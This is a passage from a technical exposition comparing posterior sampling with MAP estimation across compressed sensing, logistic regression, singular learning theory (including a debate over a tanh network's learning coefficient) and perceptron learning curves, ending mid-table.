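Compressed sensing recovers a signal from far fewer linear measurements than it has coordinates, as in a shortened MRI scan. In the classical theory, the signal belongs to a given set, such as the vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries, and the method must recover every signal in that set. *Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that signals come from some distribution $R$, which may cover the whole space. With $n$ measurements, the measurement matrix has independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, and each measurement has noise variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the noise vector has length about $\sigma$. The estimator is a single posterior sample.

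The measure of $R$'s complexity is the approximate covering number $\mathrm{Cov}_{\eta,\delta}(R)$, the smallest number of balls of radius $\eta$ that together hold at least $1-\delta$ of the probability. Leaving out a fraction $\delta$ makes this number finite for distributions with unbounded support. For example, if $R$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $1/i$ along the $i$-th axis, the log of the covering number grows as $1/\eta^2$.

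Two results bracket the number of measurements. For any $\eta \ge \sigma$, a constant times $\log \mathrm{Cov}_{\eta,0.01}(R)$ measurements suffice for a posterior sample to come within a constant times $\eta$ of the truth with 97% probability. Conversely, if the signals lie in a ball of radius $r$, any method that achieves error $\eta$ with 99% probability from Gaussian measurements needs at least a constant times

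$$\frac{\log \mathrm{Cov}(R)}{\log(1 + r^2/\sigma^2)},$$

with the covering number taken at a comparable radius and coverage. Posterior sampling is thus optimal up to constants and a logarithmic factor, for every distribution separately.

The proof starts from two small, well-separated balls, each holding half the probability. A sample has a large error only if it falls in the ball that does not contain the truth. Jalal and colleagues show that each such confusion has probability at most the overlap between the two distributions of measurements, which is one minus their total variation distance. A random Gaussian matrix keeps distant points apart, so this overlap shrinks exponentially with the number of measurements. With many balls, the proof adds up the probabilities of confusion, so the number of measurements needed depends on the log of the number of balls and not on the prior's density.

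"Near-optimal" here allows a factor of two in the error. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) states the guarantee in its simplest form: if any algorithm gets within $r$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$, a posterior sample gets within $2r$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Given the data, the truth and the sample have the same distribution, so the algorithm's answer is within $r$ of each with probability $1-\delta$. It is within $r$ of both with probability at least $1-2\delta$, and then the truth and the sample are within $2r$ of each other. This argument needs no assumption about the prior's shape. Under the Gaussian prior, however, the theorem gives no reason to prefer sampling, because sampling increases the error by a factor of only $\sqrt 2$ and MAP avoids even that.

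#### Robustness to a wrong prior

In practice, we sample with a learned prior $P$ in place of $R$. The upper bound still holds if the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $R$, the smallest average distance we have to move probability to turn one into the other, is at most $\sigma$. This condition requires a more accurate prior when the measurements are less noisy.

MAP has no comparable protection. Adding the spike to a purely broad prior moves a thousandth of the probability a distance of about 10, which is a Wasserstein distance of about 0.01. That change is negligible compared with the noise vector, which has length 10 at $v = 1$, yet it replaces the MAP estimate with zero. Jalal and colleagues give an extreme example in which 1% of signals are the all-zero image and the rest come from a continuous distribution. MAP then always returns the all-zero image and is wrong 99% of the time.

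#### The experiments

Jalal and colleagues tested the method on photographs of faces with 196,608 pixel values each. One prior was Glow, an invertible network that turns a Gaussian vector $z$ into an image, trained on CelebA-HQ. The other was NCSNv2, a network that outputs the gradient of the log density, trained on FFHQ. They sampled with Langevin dynamics, starting from a noise level above the true one and lowering it in stages, because plain Langevin dynamics explored too slowly.

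On CelebA-HQ, sampling reconstructed images more accurately than MAP when there were fewer than 35,000 measurements, or 18% of the number of pixel values. On FFHQ, it did so below 40,000. The test sets were small, with 10 and 18 images respectively. A modified MAP from earlier work, which re-weights the prior and tunes the optimiser to minimise reconstruction error on held-out images, recovered faces about as accurately as sampling. It did this despite reaching a lower posterior density than standard MAP, so a point estimate can do well on this task if it is not optimised all the way to the posterior's maximum.

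Filling in missing hair and background made the difference visible. MAP returned the same washed-out face from every starting point, and the sampler returned a variety of faces that fitted the remaining pixels. The squared length of $z$ per coordinate was 0.007 for MAP and about 1 for the samples, as for real draws from the prior. This is the shell again: MAP had gone almost to the centre, where Glow has hardly any probability. (The search ran over $z$, and a maximisation over pixels would have had a different answer, for the reasons of coordinates given earlier.)

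### Extensions since 2025

Gaussian measurement matrices simplify proofs, but an MRI scanner samples an image's Fourier transform. Adcock and Huang (2025), in *How many measurements are enough?*, extend the upper bound to general measurement and noise distributions. For randomly chosen rows of an orthogonal transform, the required number of measurements is multiplied by a factor called coherence, which is large when one measurement can capture much of the difference between two possible signals. They also bound the covering number for priors of practical interest. For a network that generates signals from $k$ latent numbers and whose output changes at a bounded rate, the log of the covering number grows as $k$ times a logarithm. For vectors with $s$ nonzero entries, it grows as $s\log(d/s)$, which matches the classical theory.

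One-bit sensing, where the device records only the sign of each measurement, loses the most information of any case the theory now covers. Ma, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing*, find that the number of measurements needed still scales with the log covering number, multiplied by $1/\eta^2$ when the noise level $\sigma$ is below the target error $\eta$ and by $\sigma^2/\eta^4$ when it is above. Under their bound, halving the target error in the noisy case takes at least sixteen times as many measurements. Their guarantee fails if the learned prior is too far from the true one, because its posterior may then put little probability near the signal.

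These theorems all assume that we can sample from the posterior, which may be impossible in reasonable time. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves that no general method is efficient, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Xun and colleagues give a simplified version of the hard case. Each signal is a random bit string $s$ followed by $f(s)$, with a little noise added, where $f$ is easy to compute but hard to invert. Such signals are easy to generate, but if the measurements reveal only the $f(s)$ part, sampling from the posterior requires finding a matching $s$, which means inverting $f$.

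Nothing suggests that photographs hide codes of this kind, but practical samplers have trouble with much easier problems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested diffusion-based samplers on linear measurements with a Gaussian-mixture prior, where their output can be compared with the exact posterior. Some missed the weaker mode, and some collapsed into a small part of a mode. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) shows failures even when the posterior has a single peak. An experiment that labels its output "posterior samples" may therefore not be testing posterior sampling.

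Two results give conditions under which sampling provably works. Xun and colleagues start from a rough reconstruction, such as the LASSO's. If the log density of the prior is concave in a large enough region around the truth, their algorithm reaches twice the best achievable error in polynomial time. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (Lee, Xu and Chi, 2026) studies signals whose coordinates are each exactly zero with high probability and Gaussian otherwise. It proves that Langevin dynamics with gradually decreasing smoothing samples from the posterior in polynomial time, without a rough reconstruction to start from and with close to the minimum number of measurements. The guarantee requires an accurately trained diffusion model, and its bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the dimension. The prior puts positive probability on the single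 point zero, where the density is infinite, so the strict MAP estimate is the zero vector whatever the measurements.

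## Logistic regression and a small tanh network: how much data makes the two agree

With linear measurements and a Gaussian prior, the posterior is Gaussian for any amount of data. In logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the posterior becomes Gaussian only as data accumulate. This happens quickly with few coefficients, but with many, a posterior sample's individual predictions come close to those of the MAP estimate long before the full posterior looks like a Gaussian centred at that estimate. In neural networks, surfaces of parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and then the ratio between the errors of MAP estimation and posterior sampling can stay fixed however much data arrive.

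### Expanding the energy around its minimum

Logistic regression gives a yes the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot x_i})$ at input $x_i$. Its energy is

$$E(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\log\big(1+e^{\theta\cdot x_i}\big) - y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i\Big] + R(\theta),$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a yes and 0 for a no. The Laplace approximation starts at the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$, where the gradient is zero, and expands:

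$$E(\theta) = E(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta) + \text{cubic and higher terms}, \qquad H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top + \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta).$$

Dropping the terms above second order leaves a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. This works because $H$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the posterior's width shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. At that distance from the peak, the quadratic term stays near one nat, while the cubic term is of order $n \cdot n^{-3/2} = 1/\sqrt n$.

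Suppose a logistic regression has one coefficient, the log odds of success, with a flat prior, and 80 of 100 trials succeed. The MAP estimate is $\log 4 = 1.386$. The curvature there is $100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 16$, so the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of 0.250. The exact posterior has mean 1.405 and standard deviation 0.253. It is skewed slightly towards larger values because the cubic term lowers the energy by about 0.025 nats one standard deviation above the MAP estimate.

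The Bernstein-von Mises theorem generalises this result for large samples. If the model is correct, $d$ is fixed, the data can identify the true parameters, and the prior has positive density around them, the total variation distance between the posterior and a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate goes to zero as the sample grows. (Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.) This Gaussian does not depend on the prior. The estimate scatters around the true parameters with the same covariance as the Gaussian, so a region with 95% posterior probability contains the true parameters in about 95% of repeated experiments.

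In this limit, the expected excess log loss on a new observation is $d/2n$ nats for the MAP estimate and for the averaged posterior prediction, and $d/n$ nats for a single posterior sample. The linear-Gaussian case has the same factor of two.

### A thousand coefficients

Now suppose there are 1,000 separate groups of trials, each with its own log odds, and 80% of the trials in every group succeed. The posterior is then a product of 1,000 copies of the one above. The table uses the average of the 1,000 log odds to compare this posterior with its Laplace approximation.

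| Trials per group | Total $n$ | $n/d^2$ | Typical gap between sample and MAP, per coefficient | Shift of the average, in standard deviations | Posterior probability of the nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.24 | 94% |

In the first row, a sample's prediction for any one group is already close to MAP's, since a gap of 0.25 in log odds moves a probability of 0.80 by about 0.04. But every coefficient's posterior mean lies slightly above its MAP value, so the shifts don't cancel across a thousand coefficients. The posterior mean of the average log odds is 0.019 above the MAP estimate, with a standard deviation of only 0.008, so an interval centred on the MAP estimate misses two thirds of the posterior.

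The same calculation gives the general rate. With $n/d$ observations per coefficient, the Gaussian shape has a relative error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in each direction, and combining $d$ independent directions multiplies this by $\sqrt d$, for a total of order $d/\sqrt n$. The Gaussian approximation to the joint posterior is therefore accurate only when $n$ is well above $d^2$, although predictions for individual groups agree once $n$ is well above $d$.

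Katsevich (2023), in *Improved Dimension Dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem via a New Laplace Approximation Bound*, proves that $n \gg d^2$ is enough for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, up to a factor that depends on the model. The best earlier condition was $n \gg d^3$. Katsevich also showed in a companion paper that $n \gg d^2$ is in general necessary, and derived a correction for the skewness visible in the example. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, derive error bounds that a user can compute from the data without knowing the true parameters. Their bounds also cover the posterior mean and variance, which a bound on total variation alone does not control.

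A strong prior relaxes the requirement. *Dimension free nonasymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Spokoiny, 2022) keeps the cubic condition but replaces $d$ with an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data outweigh the prior. This condition can hold even when $d$ is huge, because the prior already makes the posterior nearly Gaussian in directions where the data have little influence.

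### When the best fit is a surface

All of this assumes a minimum that curves upwards in every direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the posterior's Gaussian limit as a result for "regular" models, which have a unique best setting and an invertible curvature matrix. Neural networks generally aren't regular. If a hidden unit has output weight zero, its input weights have no effect on the prediction, so the curvature in those directions is zero however large $n$ becomes.

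Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the count of parameters with a measure of volume. Let $K(\theta)$ be the expected excess log loss of setting $\theta$ over the best setting, and $V(\epsilon)$ the prior volume where $K(\theta) \le \epsilon$. As Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, set out, for small $\epsilon$

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

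The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry, and $m$ is its multiplicity. For $K = \theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, the region where $K \le \epsilon$ is a disc with area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. This is half the number of parameters, as at every regular minimum. For $K = \theta_1^2\theta_2^2$, the best fits form a cross, and the area where $|\theta_1\theta_2| \le \sqrt\epsilon$ is of order $\sqrt\epsilon\,\log(1/\epsilon)$. Hence $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, so this two-parameter model has the same volume exponent as a regular model with one parameter.

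After $n$ observations the posterior cannot easily distinguish settings with $K$ below $1/n$ from the best. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and minus its logarithm is the entropy cost in Watanabe's expansion,

$$-\log\int p(D|\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta = nL_n(\theta_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_P(1),$$

where $\theta_0$ is a best setting and $L_n$ the average loss on the data. The left side is the free energy of the posterior, the smallest value of the $F(\mu)$ defined at the start. For a regular model, integrating the Laplace approximation gives the same formula with $\lambda = d/2$, because $\tfrac12\log\det H$ grows like $\tfrac d2\log n$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that $\lambda$ is below $d/2$ whenever the set of best fits has positive dimension.

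The version of the theorem in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states its hypotheses explicitly. One is that the second moment of the log-likelihood ratio between $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ is at most a constant times $K(\theta)$, so parameter settings that are nearly as good as $\theta_0$ on average are also nearly as good on most individual observations. The $O_P(1)$ remainder stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows for a fixed model, but the theorem doesn't bound it in terms of the number of parameters.

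The expansion changes the two-basin trade-off slightly, because the volume ratio between two regions with different $\lambda$ grows with $n$, whereas the ratio between two regular basins is fixed. If one region fits better by 0.01 nats per observation and the other has a $\lambda$ smaller by 50, the better-fitting region has more posterior mass once $0.01\,n$ exceeds $50\log n$. Ignoring the remainder, this takes about 55,000 observations.

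### Three errors that no longer agree

The error of the averaged posterior prediction is the increase in expected free energy from one more observation, less the unavoidable loss. Differentiating the free energy's $\lambda\log n$ term gives an error of $\lambda/n$. Watanabe also derives the errors of the other learners in his 2009 textbook, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. A posterior sample has error $(\lambda+\nu)/n$, where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, is half the sum over training examples of the posterior variance of the log likelihood. In a correct regular model, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, which gives the $d/n$ above.

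For maximum likelihood, and for MAP with a smooth prior, the error is $1/n$ times the expected gain in log likelihood of the best-fitting parameter setting over the true one, so it depends on how well the model can fit noise. In a regular model this gain is $d/2$ nats. A singular model might fit noise in many directions, and maximisation picks the one that increases the likelihood most, however small a volume it occupies.

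The smallest case of reduced-rank regression, whose coefficients Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated in 2005, makes the difference easy to see. Let

$$y = a\,(b\cdot x) + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ has 100 independent standard Gaussian inputs, $a$ is a number, $b$ a vector of 100 numbers, and both have standard Gaussian priors. The noise has variance 1. Only the product $w = ab$ affects predictions, so this is linear regression written with one redundant parameter.

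Suppose first that the outputs are independent of the inputs. Setting $a = 0$ then gives a perfect fit for every $b$, and keeping $K$ below $\epsilon$ constrains only $a$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Least squares estimates $w$ as $z/\sqrt n$, where $z$ is a vector of 100 standard Gaussians that come entirely from the noise. For large $n$ this is also the MAP estimate, because the prior's penalty becomes negligible. Its gain is $|z|^2/2$, which averages 50 nats, and its error is $50/n$.

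To follow the noise so closely, $b$ has to point along $z$, and very little of the prior volume lies in that direction. The Gaussian priors on $a$ and $b$ give $w$ a density proportional to $|w|^{-99}$ near zero. With that prior, numerical integration of the posterior gives an error of $4.9/n$ for a single posterior sample and $0.5/n$ for the averaged predictions.

| Truth | Learning coefficient | Posterior average, error $\times\, n$ | Posterior sample, error $\times\, n$ | MAP, error $\times\, n$ |
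|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs unrelated to inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 50 |
| Outputs depend on inputs | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

In the top row, MAP's error is ten times the sample's and a hundred times the average's, and these ratios do not shrink with more data. The absolute gaps do go to zero, so the predictions converge. In the second row, where the true $a$ and $b$ are not zero, the model behaves like a regular one with 100 parameters. MAP then has the same error as the average and a lower error than the sample.

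Like other MAP results, this one also depends on the choice of coordinates. If $w$ itself is the parameter, the same prior has infinite density at $w = 0$, so MAP would return exactly zero, which would be perfect for the top row but useless for the bottom row.

The true $w$ does not have to be exactly zero for the errors to look like those in the top row. If it has length 0.01, the sampling noise in its estimate has length $10/\sqrt n$, which is larger than the signal until $n$ is about a million. When $n$ is well below that, $w$ cannot be distinguished from zero.

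### A tanh network that learns zero

Calculating $\lambda$ for a nonlinear network is much harder. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of $h$ tanh units, trained on outputs that are pure noise around zero. If the weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, the model is regular, and with a single output $\lambda = h/2$. Training those weights too adds parameters but lowers the error. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the averaged posterior prediction has an error of about $500{,}000/n$ when those weights are fixed, and at most about $13{,}737/n$ when they are trained.

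For one input and one output, earlier work gives the exact coefficient,

$$\lambda = \frac{h + q^2 + q}{4q+2}, \qquad q = \lfloor\sqrt h\rfloor.$$

At $h = 128$ this is 5.65, compared with 128 for half the parameter count.

Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, uses this very case, with 256 parameters, to argue that the theory's limit is irrelevant at any realistic data size. The network is

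$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{128} a_j\tanh(b_j x),$$

with standard Gaussian inputs and the zero function as its target. The blog post puts the theoretical coefficient at 64. Setting all the $a_j$ to zero makes the output zero for every choice of the $b_j$, which leaves 128 constrained directions and an upper bound of $128/2$. Vaintrob took the bound to be exact.

$\lambda$ is below 64 because the inner weights can shrink too; 64 is correct for a network whose inner weights are fixed at random. In powers of $x$, the output's coefficients are proportional to $\sum_j a_jb_j$, $\sum_j a_jb_j^3$, $\sum_j a_jb_j^5$ and so on. If all the $b_j$ are small, the higher sums are negligible, and the $a_j$ need to satisfy only the first few constraints. Watanabe bounds $\lambda$ by letting the $b_j$ have size about $n^{-t}$ and choosing the best $t$. Shrinking 128 weights reduces the log volume by $128\,t\log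 n$ nats, which is $2.8\log n$ at the best value, $t \approx 0.022$. About 11 constraints remain, and they reduce it by another $2.8\log n$. The total is $\tfrac12\sqrt h\,\log n$, or $5.66\log n$, within a fraction of a per cent of the exact value.

### The Hermite-mode argument

Vaintrob's main argument concerns finite $n$ and doesn't need the number 64. It starts by expanding the network's output in Hermite polynomials $h_k$, which are orthonormal under the Gaussian input distribution:

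$$f = \sum_k c_k h_k, \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)^2\big] = \sum_k c_k^2 .$$

The expected loss is thus a sum over modes. Since tanh is odd, only odd $k$ appear. The coefficients fall quickly because tanh is analytic, at a rate that depends on the distance from the real line to its nearest pole, at $i\pi/2$. For inner weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients fall roughly like $e^{-\pi\sqrt k}$.

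With $n$ observations, a mode whose $c_k^2$ lies well below $1/n$ has no noticeable effect on the likelihood. The active modes are therefore those with $k$ below about $(\log n/\pi)^2$, half of them odd. Each works like one constrained direction and contributes at most about $1/2$ to the effective coefficient $\hat\lambda(n)$, the rate at which the free energy is growing with $\log n$ at that data size. Ignoring constant factors in front of the exponential,

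$$\hat\lambda(n) \lesssim \tfrac14\Big(\frac{\log n}{\pi}\Big)^2 .$$

| Observations $n$ | Highest active mode $k$ | Approximate bound on $\hat\lambda(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 5 | 1.2 |
| $10^6$ | 19 | 4.8 |
| $3\times10^6$ | 23 | 5.6 |
| $10^9$ | 44 | 11 |
| $7\times10^{21}$ | 256 | 64 |

If the limit were 64, the network could not reach it before about $10^{22}$ observations, which is what Vaintrob means by calling the required data astronomical. The correct coefficient is 5.65, and this changes the conclusion for the 256-parameter network because the bound passes 5.65 at about three million observations.

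A rough calculation suggests that the limiting behaviour begins at about three million observations. Reducing every $b_j$ by one per cent loses 1.28 nats of volume, but it also reduces $c_k$ by about $k$ per cent, which recovers about $0.01k$ nats for each active mode. Shrinking therefore starts to give a net gain when the active odd $k$ add up to 128. This happens when the highest active $k$ is about 23, which it is at that sample size. Until then the inner weights stay at their ordinary size and $\hat\lambda$ rises with the square of $\log n$. Afterwards the weights shrink as more data arrive, and $\hat\lambda$ should level off near 5.65. The omitted constants could easily move the crossover by a factor of ten or more.

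Three million observations for 256 parameters is still about 12,000 per parameter, far more than in ordinary training. The number of observations needed also grows quickly with width. Equating the bound with $\tfrac12\sqrt h$ gives $n \approx \exp(4.4\,h^{1/4})$, which is about $2\times10^{19}$ for 10,000 hidden units. Vaintrob's point therefore holds for wide tanh networks on this task, but not for the small one in the example.

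Vaintrob describes the upper bound as easy to make rigorous. The post does not prove the actual growth rates, $(\log n)^2$ for $\hat\lambda$ and $(\log n)^3$ for the free energy, which come from an Ansatz that treats the active modes as unrelated. To test the Ansatz, Vaintrob computed the infinite-data loss to very high accuracy, using a numerical integration rule for Gaussian averages, and sampled the posterior at a range of inverse temperatures, which take the place of $n$ for this loss. The measured $\hat\lambda$ was close to linear in $(\log n)^2$, but Vaintrob cautions that sampling at such low temperatures is finicky and that the measurements may be flawed.

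### Replies from singular learning theory

In the comments, Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed to an upper bound far below 64. Vaintrob accepted the correction and added that Watanabe had sent the same one by email. But Vaintrob maintained that the fundamental issue remained, since the coefficient still grows with the width while the free energy at moderate $n$ does not.

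Gerraty accepted this for the tanh network ("I think I buy that without doing the maths") but disputed how far it generalises. For some two-layer linear networks, and some with the piecewise-linear ReLU activation, $\lambda$ does not depend on the width, so the argument gives a required data size that stays constant as the network widens. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that activations with sparse power series also have low coefficients. The post exempts highly symmetric tasks on linear models, shallow quadratic models and models with around 20 parameters, so the dispute is over how typical the tanh example is.

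Another commenter raised *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025), which shows that estimates of the learning coefficient in transformer language models are insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain strength. The estimates then describe a simplified data distribution, and the sampling temperature sets how much detail remains. Vaintrob considered this unrelated, because it simplifies the data and then studies the geometry of the resulting loss as before. But on both accounts, an estimate made at finite $n$ may differ from the coefficient of the true loss.

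Vaintrob had made a broader objection in an earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. A small change to the loss usually destroys an exact singularity, so the theorem's limit may describe a regular model even when the network behaves like a singular one at every practical $n$. One example is factorising a weight matrix into two thinner ones. The theory gives a distinctive prediction if some singular values of the target are exactly zero and a clear gap separates them from the rest. In trained networks, the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, without a gap. Vaintrob reports that the prediction then fails even to leading order, but leaves out much of the calculation. The failure is milder in the rank-one regression above, where the truth is near zero and the errors match the singular model's until there is enough data to distinguish the truth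 from zero.

Both sides rely on the same measurement. For a best setting $\theta_0$, the estimator is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\beta[L_n(\theta)] - L_n(\theta_0)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and the average runs over samples near $\theta_0$. For a Gaussian basin it gives $d/2$, the half nat per direction from the two-basin example. It measures the local growth of volume whatever causes it, provided that the sampler works.

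Hitchcock and Hoogland tested that condition on deep linear networks, where Aoyagi has calculated the true coefficients. Standard convergence theorems for Langevin sampling don't apply there, because the energy of a network with $M$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2M$ and its gradient grows too fast. In practice, a Langevin sampler that adapts its step size separately for each parameter gave the most faithful estimates, in models of up to about 100 million parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) reports less reassuring results from comparing Langevin estimates with exact values for networks with only two free parameters and polynomial activations. With quadratic activations, sampling underestimated the coefficient by 9.7% for one layer and 75.2% for five.

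## The perceptron: maximum margin, random consistent weights and rare clusters

Logistic regression gives every label some chance of being wrong, and this noise smooths its posterior into a Gaussian. If labels are never wrong, each observation rules out some parameter settings and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Under a flat prior, the posterior is then uniform over the settings that fit the data and zero elsewhere, however much data arrive, and every setting that fits is a MAP estimate. The perceptron, a one-layer classifier, is the standard example, and physicists and computer scientists have calculated its learning curves in detail.

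### Version space

A perceptron with weights $w$ classifies an input $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$. In the teacher-student setting, a teacher perceptron with hidden weights $w^*$ labels $n$ inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and a student perceptron learns from these labeled examples. Both have $d$ weights, and $\alpha = n/d$ is the number of examples per weight. Only the direction of $w$ affects the labels, so the natural flat prior is uniform over a sphere.

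Student and teacher disagree on the inputs that fall between their two dividing hyperplanes, and the share of such inputs is the angle between the weight vectors divided by $\pi$. The student's error on new inputs is therefore

$$\varepsilon(R) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos R, \qquad R = \frac{w\cdot w^*}{|w|\,|w^*|},$$

where $R$ is the overlap. An overlap of 0 means guessing, and an overlap of 0.9 still leaves an error of 14%.

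The weight vectors that reproduce all $n$ labels form the version space, and the posterior is the prior restricted to it. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* compares the Gibbs algorithm, which draws one consistent vector at random, with the Bayes algorithm, which takes a majority vote over the whole version space. The paper describes the Gibbs algorithm as a "zero-temperature" limit, which here means sharpening the likelihood.

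Majority voting over the version space can at best halve the error of a random consistent vector. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the version space predicts yes for a new input. Given the data, the teacher has the same distribution as a random consistent vector, so such a vector errs with probability $2p(1-p)$ and the vote errs with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$. The label also conveys $H(p)$ bits of information, where $H$ is the binary entropy, and $2p(1-p)$ never exceeds $H(p)/2$. Haussler and colleagues sum this inequality over a sequence of examples to show that a Gibbs learner's expected number of mistakes is at most half the expected value of $-\log_2 V$, where $V$ is the prior probability of the final version space.

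A large version space therefore means few mistakes. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (Maurer, 2025) proves a related result that doesn't require a perfect fit. With high probability, a single draw from a Gibbs posterior has lower generalisation error when the hypotheses with similar or smaller training error have a larger total prior volume.

### Maximum margin as a MAP estimate

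To get a unique MAP estimate, we can start from logistic regression and let its noise vanish. Give $w$ a Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$ in each coordinate, code the labels $y_i$ as $\pm1$, and write $w = s\,v$. The posterior density of $v$ is proportional to

$$e^{-|v|^2/2}\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,y_i\,v\cdot x_i}} .$$

As $s$ grows, each factor in the product tends to 1 if $v$ classifies the example correctly and to 0 if it doesn't. The direction of a posterior sample is then uniform over the version space.

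The MAP estimate of the same posterior minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\big) + \frac{|w|^2}{2s^2}.$$

When the penalty is weak, the minimiser $w$ has a large norm, and the loss is close to $\sum_i e^{-|w|m_i}$, where $m_i = y_i\,w\cdot x_i/|w|$ is the distance of example $i$ from the dividing hyperplane. The example with the smallest distance dominates this sum, so the minimiser approaches the direction that maximises the smallest distance. This is the maximum-margin vector, which support vector machines also compute. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, recall that the minimiser of the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)$, approaches the same direction when its penalty goes to zero.

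The same posterior in the same limit thus gives two different learners. Their weight vectors are also very far apart, because the length of the MAP estimate grows only like $\log s$, while the length of a sample grows like $s\sqrt d$. The sample depends on the volume of the version space, whereas the MAP estimate depends on the small differences in logistic loss that remain between consistent vectors even when the likelihood of each is practically 1.

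### The replica method

The version space is a region in $d$ dimensions with up to $n$ faces, and its shape depends on the data. The replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, describes this region with a few numbers. It calculates the average of $\log V$ over data sets, because $\log V$ per weight is nearly the same for almost every large data set, while the average of $V$ can depend on very rare data sets.

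Averaging a logarithm is hard, so the method starts from the identity

$$\langle\log V\rangle = \lim_{r\to0}\frac{\langle V^r\rangle - 1}{r}.$$

For a whole number $r$, $V^r$ is the probability that $r$ vectors drawn independently from the prior, called replicas, all fit the same data. Averaging over the inputs couples the replicas, since for a Gaussian input $x$ the sums $w_a\cdot x$ are jointly Gaussian, with correlations equal to the overlaps between the vectors. The probability that all replicas agree with the teacher on an example therefore depends only on the order parameters, which are the overlap $R$ between a student and the teacher and the overlap $q$ between two students.

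The average of $V^r$ becomes an integral over the overlaps, in which the integrand is the exponential of $d$ times some function. For large $d$, the extremum of that function determines the result. The usual calculation then assumes that all pairs of students have the same overlap, which physicists call replica symmetry, and continues the formula from whole numbers down to $r = 0$. For a posterior sample $R = q$, because the teacher is itself distributed like a posterior sample (a Nishimori identity, which the next section explains). The result is

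$$\frac1d\langle\log V\rangle = \max_R\Big\{\tfrac12\big[\log(1-R)+R\big] + 2\alpha\int Dt\;\Phi(u)\log\Phi(u)\Big\},\qquad u = t\sqrt{\tfrac{R}{1-R}},$$

where $Dt$ denotes an average over a standard Gaussian $t$ and $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The first term falls as $R$ rises, because fewer vectors lie close to any given direction. The second rises, because vectors close to the teacher are more likely to fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives the learning curve,

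$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{1-R}} = \frac{\alpha}{\pi}\int Dt\;\frac{e^{-Rt^2/2}}{\Phi(\sqrt R\,t)} .$$

At four examples per weight the solution is $R = 0.90$.

The step from whole numbers of replicas to zero is not rigorous, and the assumption of replica symmetry can be false. *Statistical physics of complex systems* (Urbani, 2024) recounts the best-known failure, in Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's magnet model. The symmetric solution gave a negative entropy at low temperature, which is impossible for a model with discrete states. Parisi replaced it with a solution that has a hierarchy of overlaps, and mathematicians later proved Parisi's solution correct. The symmetric formulas hold for continuous perceptron weights. Aubin and colleagues cite an earlier proof for the Bayes-optimal error and give their own for convex losses with a squared-length penalty, using Gordon's inequality for comparing Gaussian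 processes.

### Three learning curves

Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give equations that cover all three learners. Solving them numerically yields these errors on new inputs:

| Examples per weight $\alpha$ | Random consistent vector | Maximum margin | Posterior vote |
|---|---|---|---|
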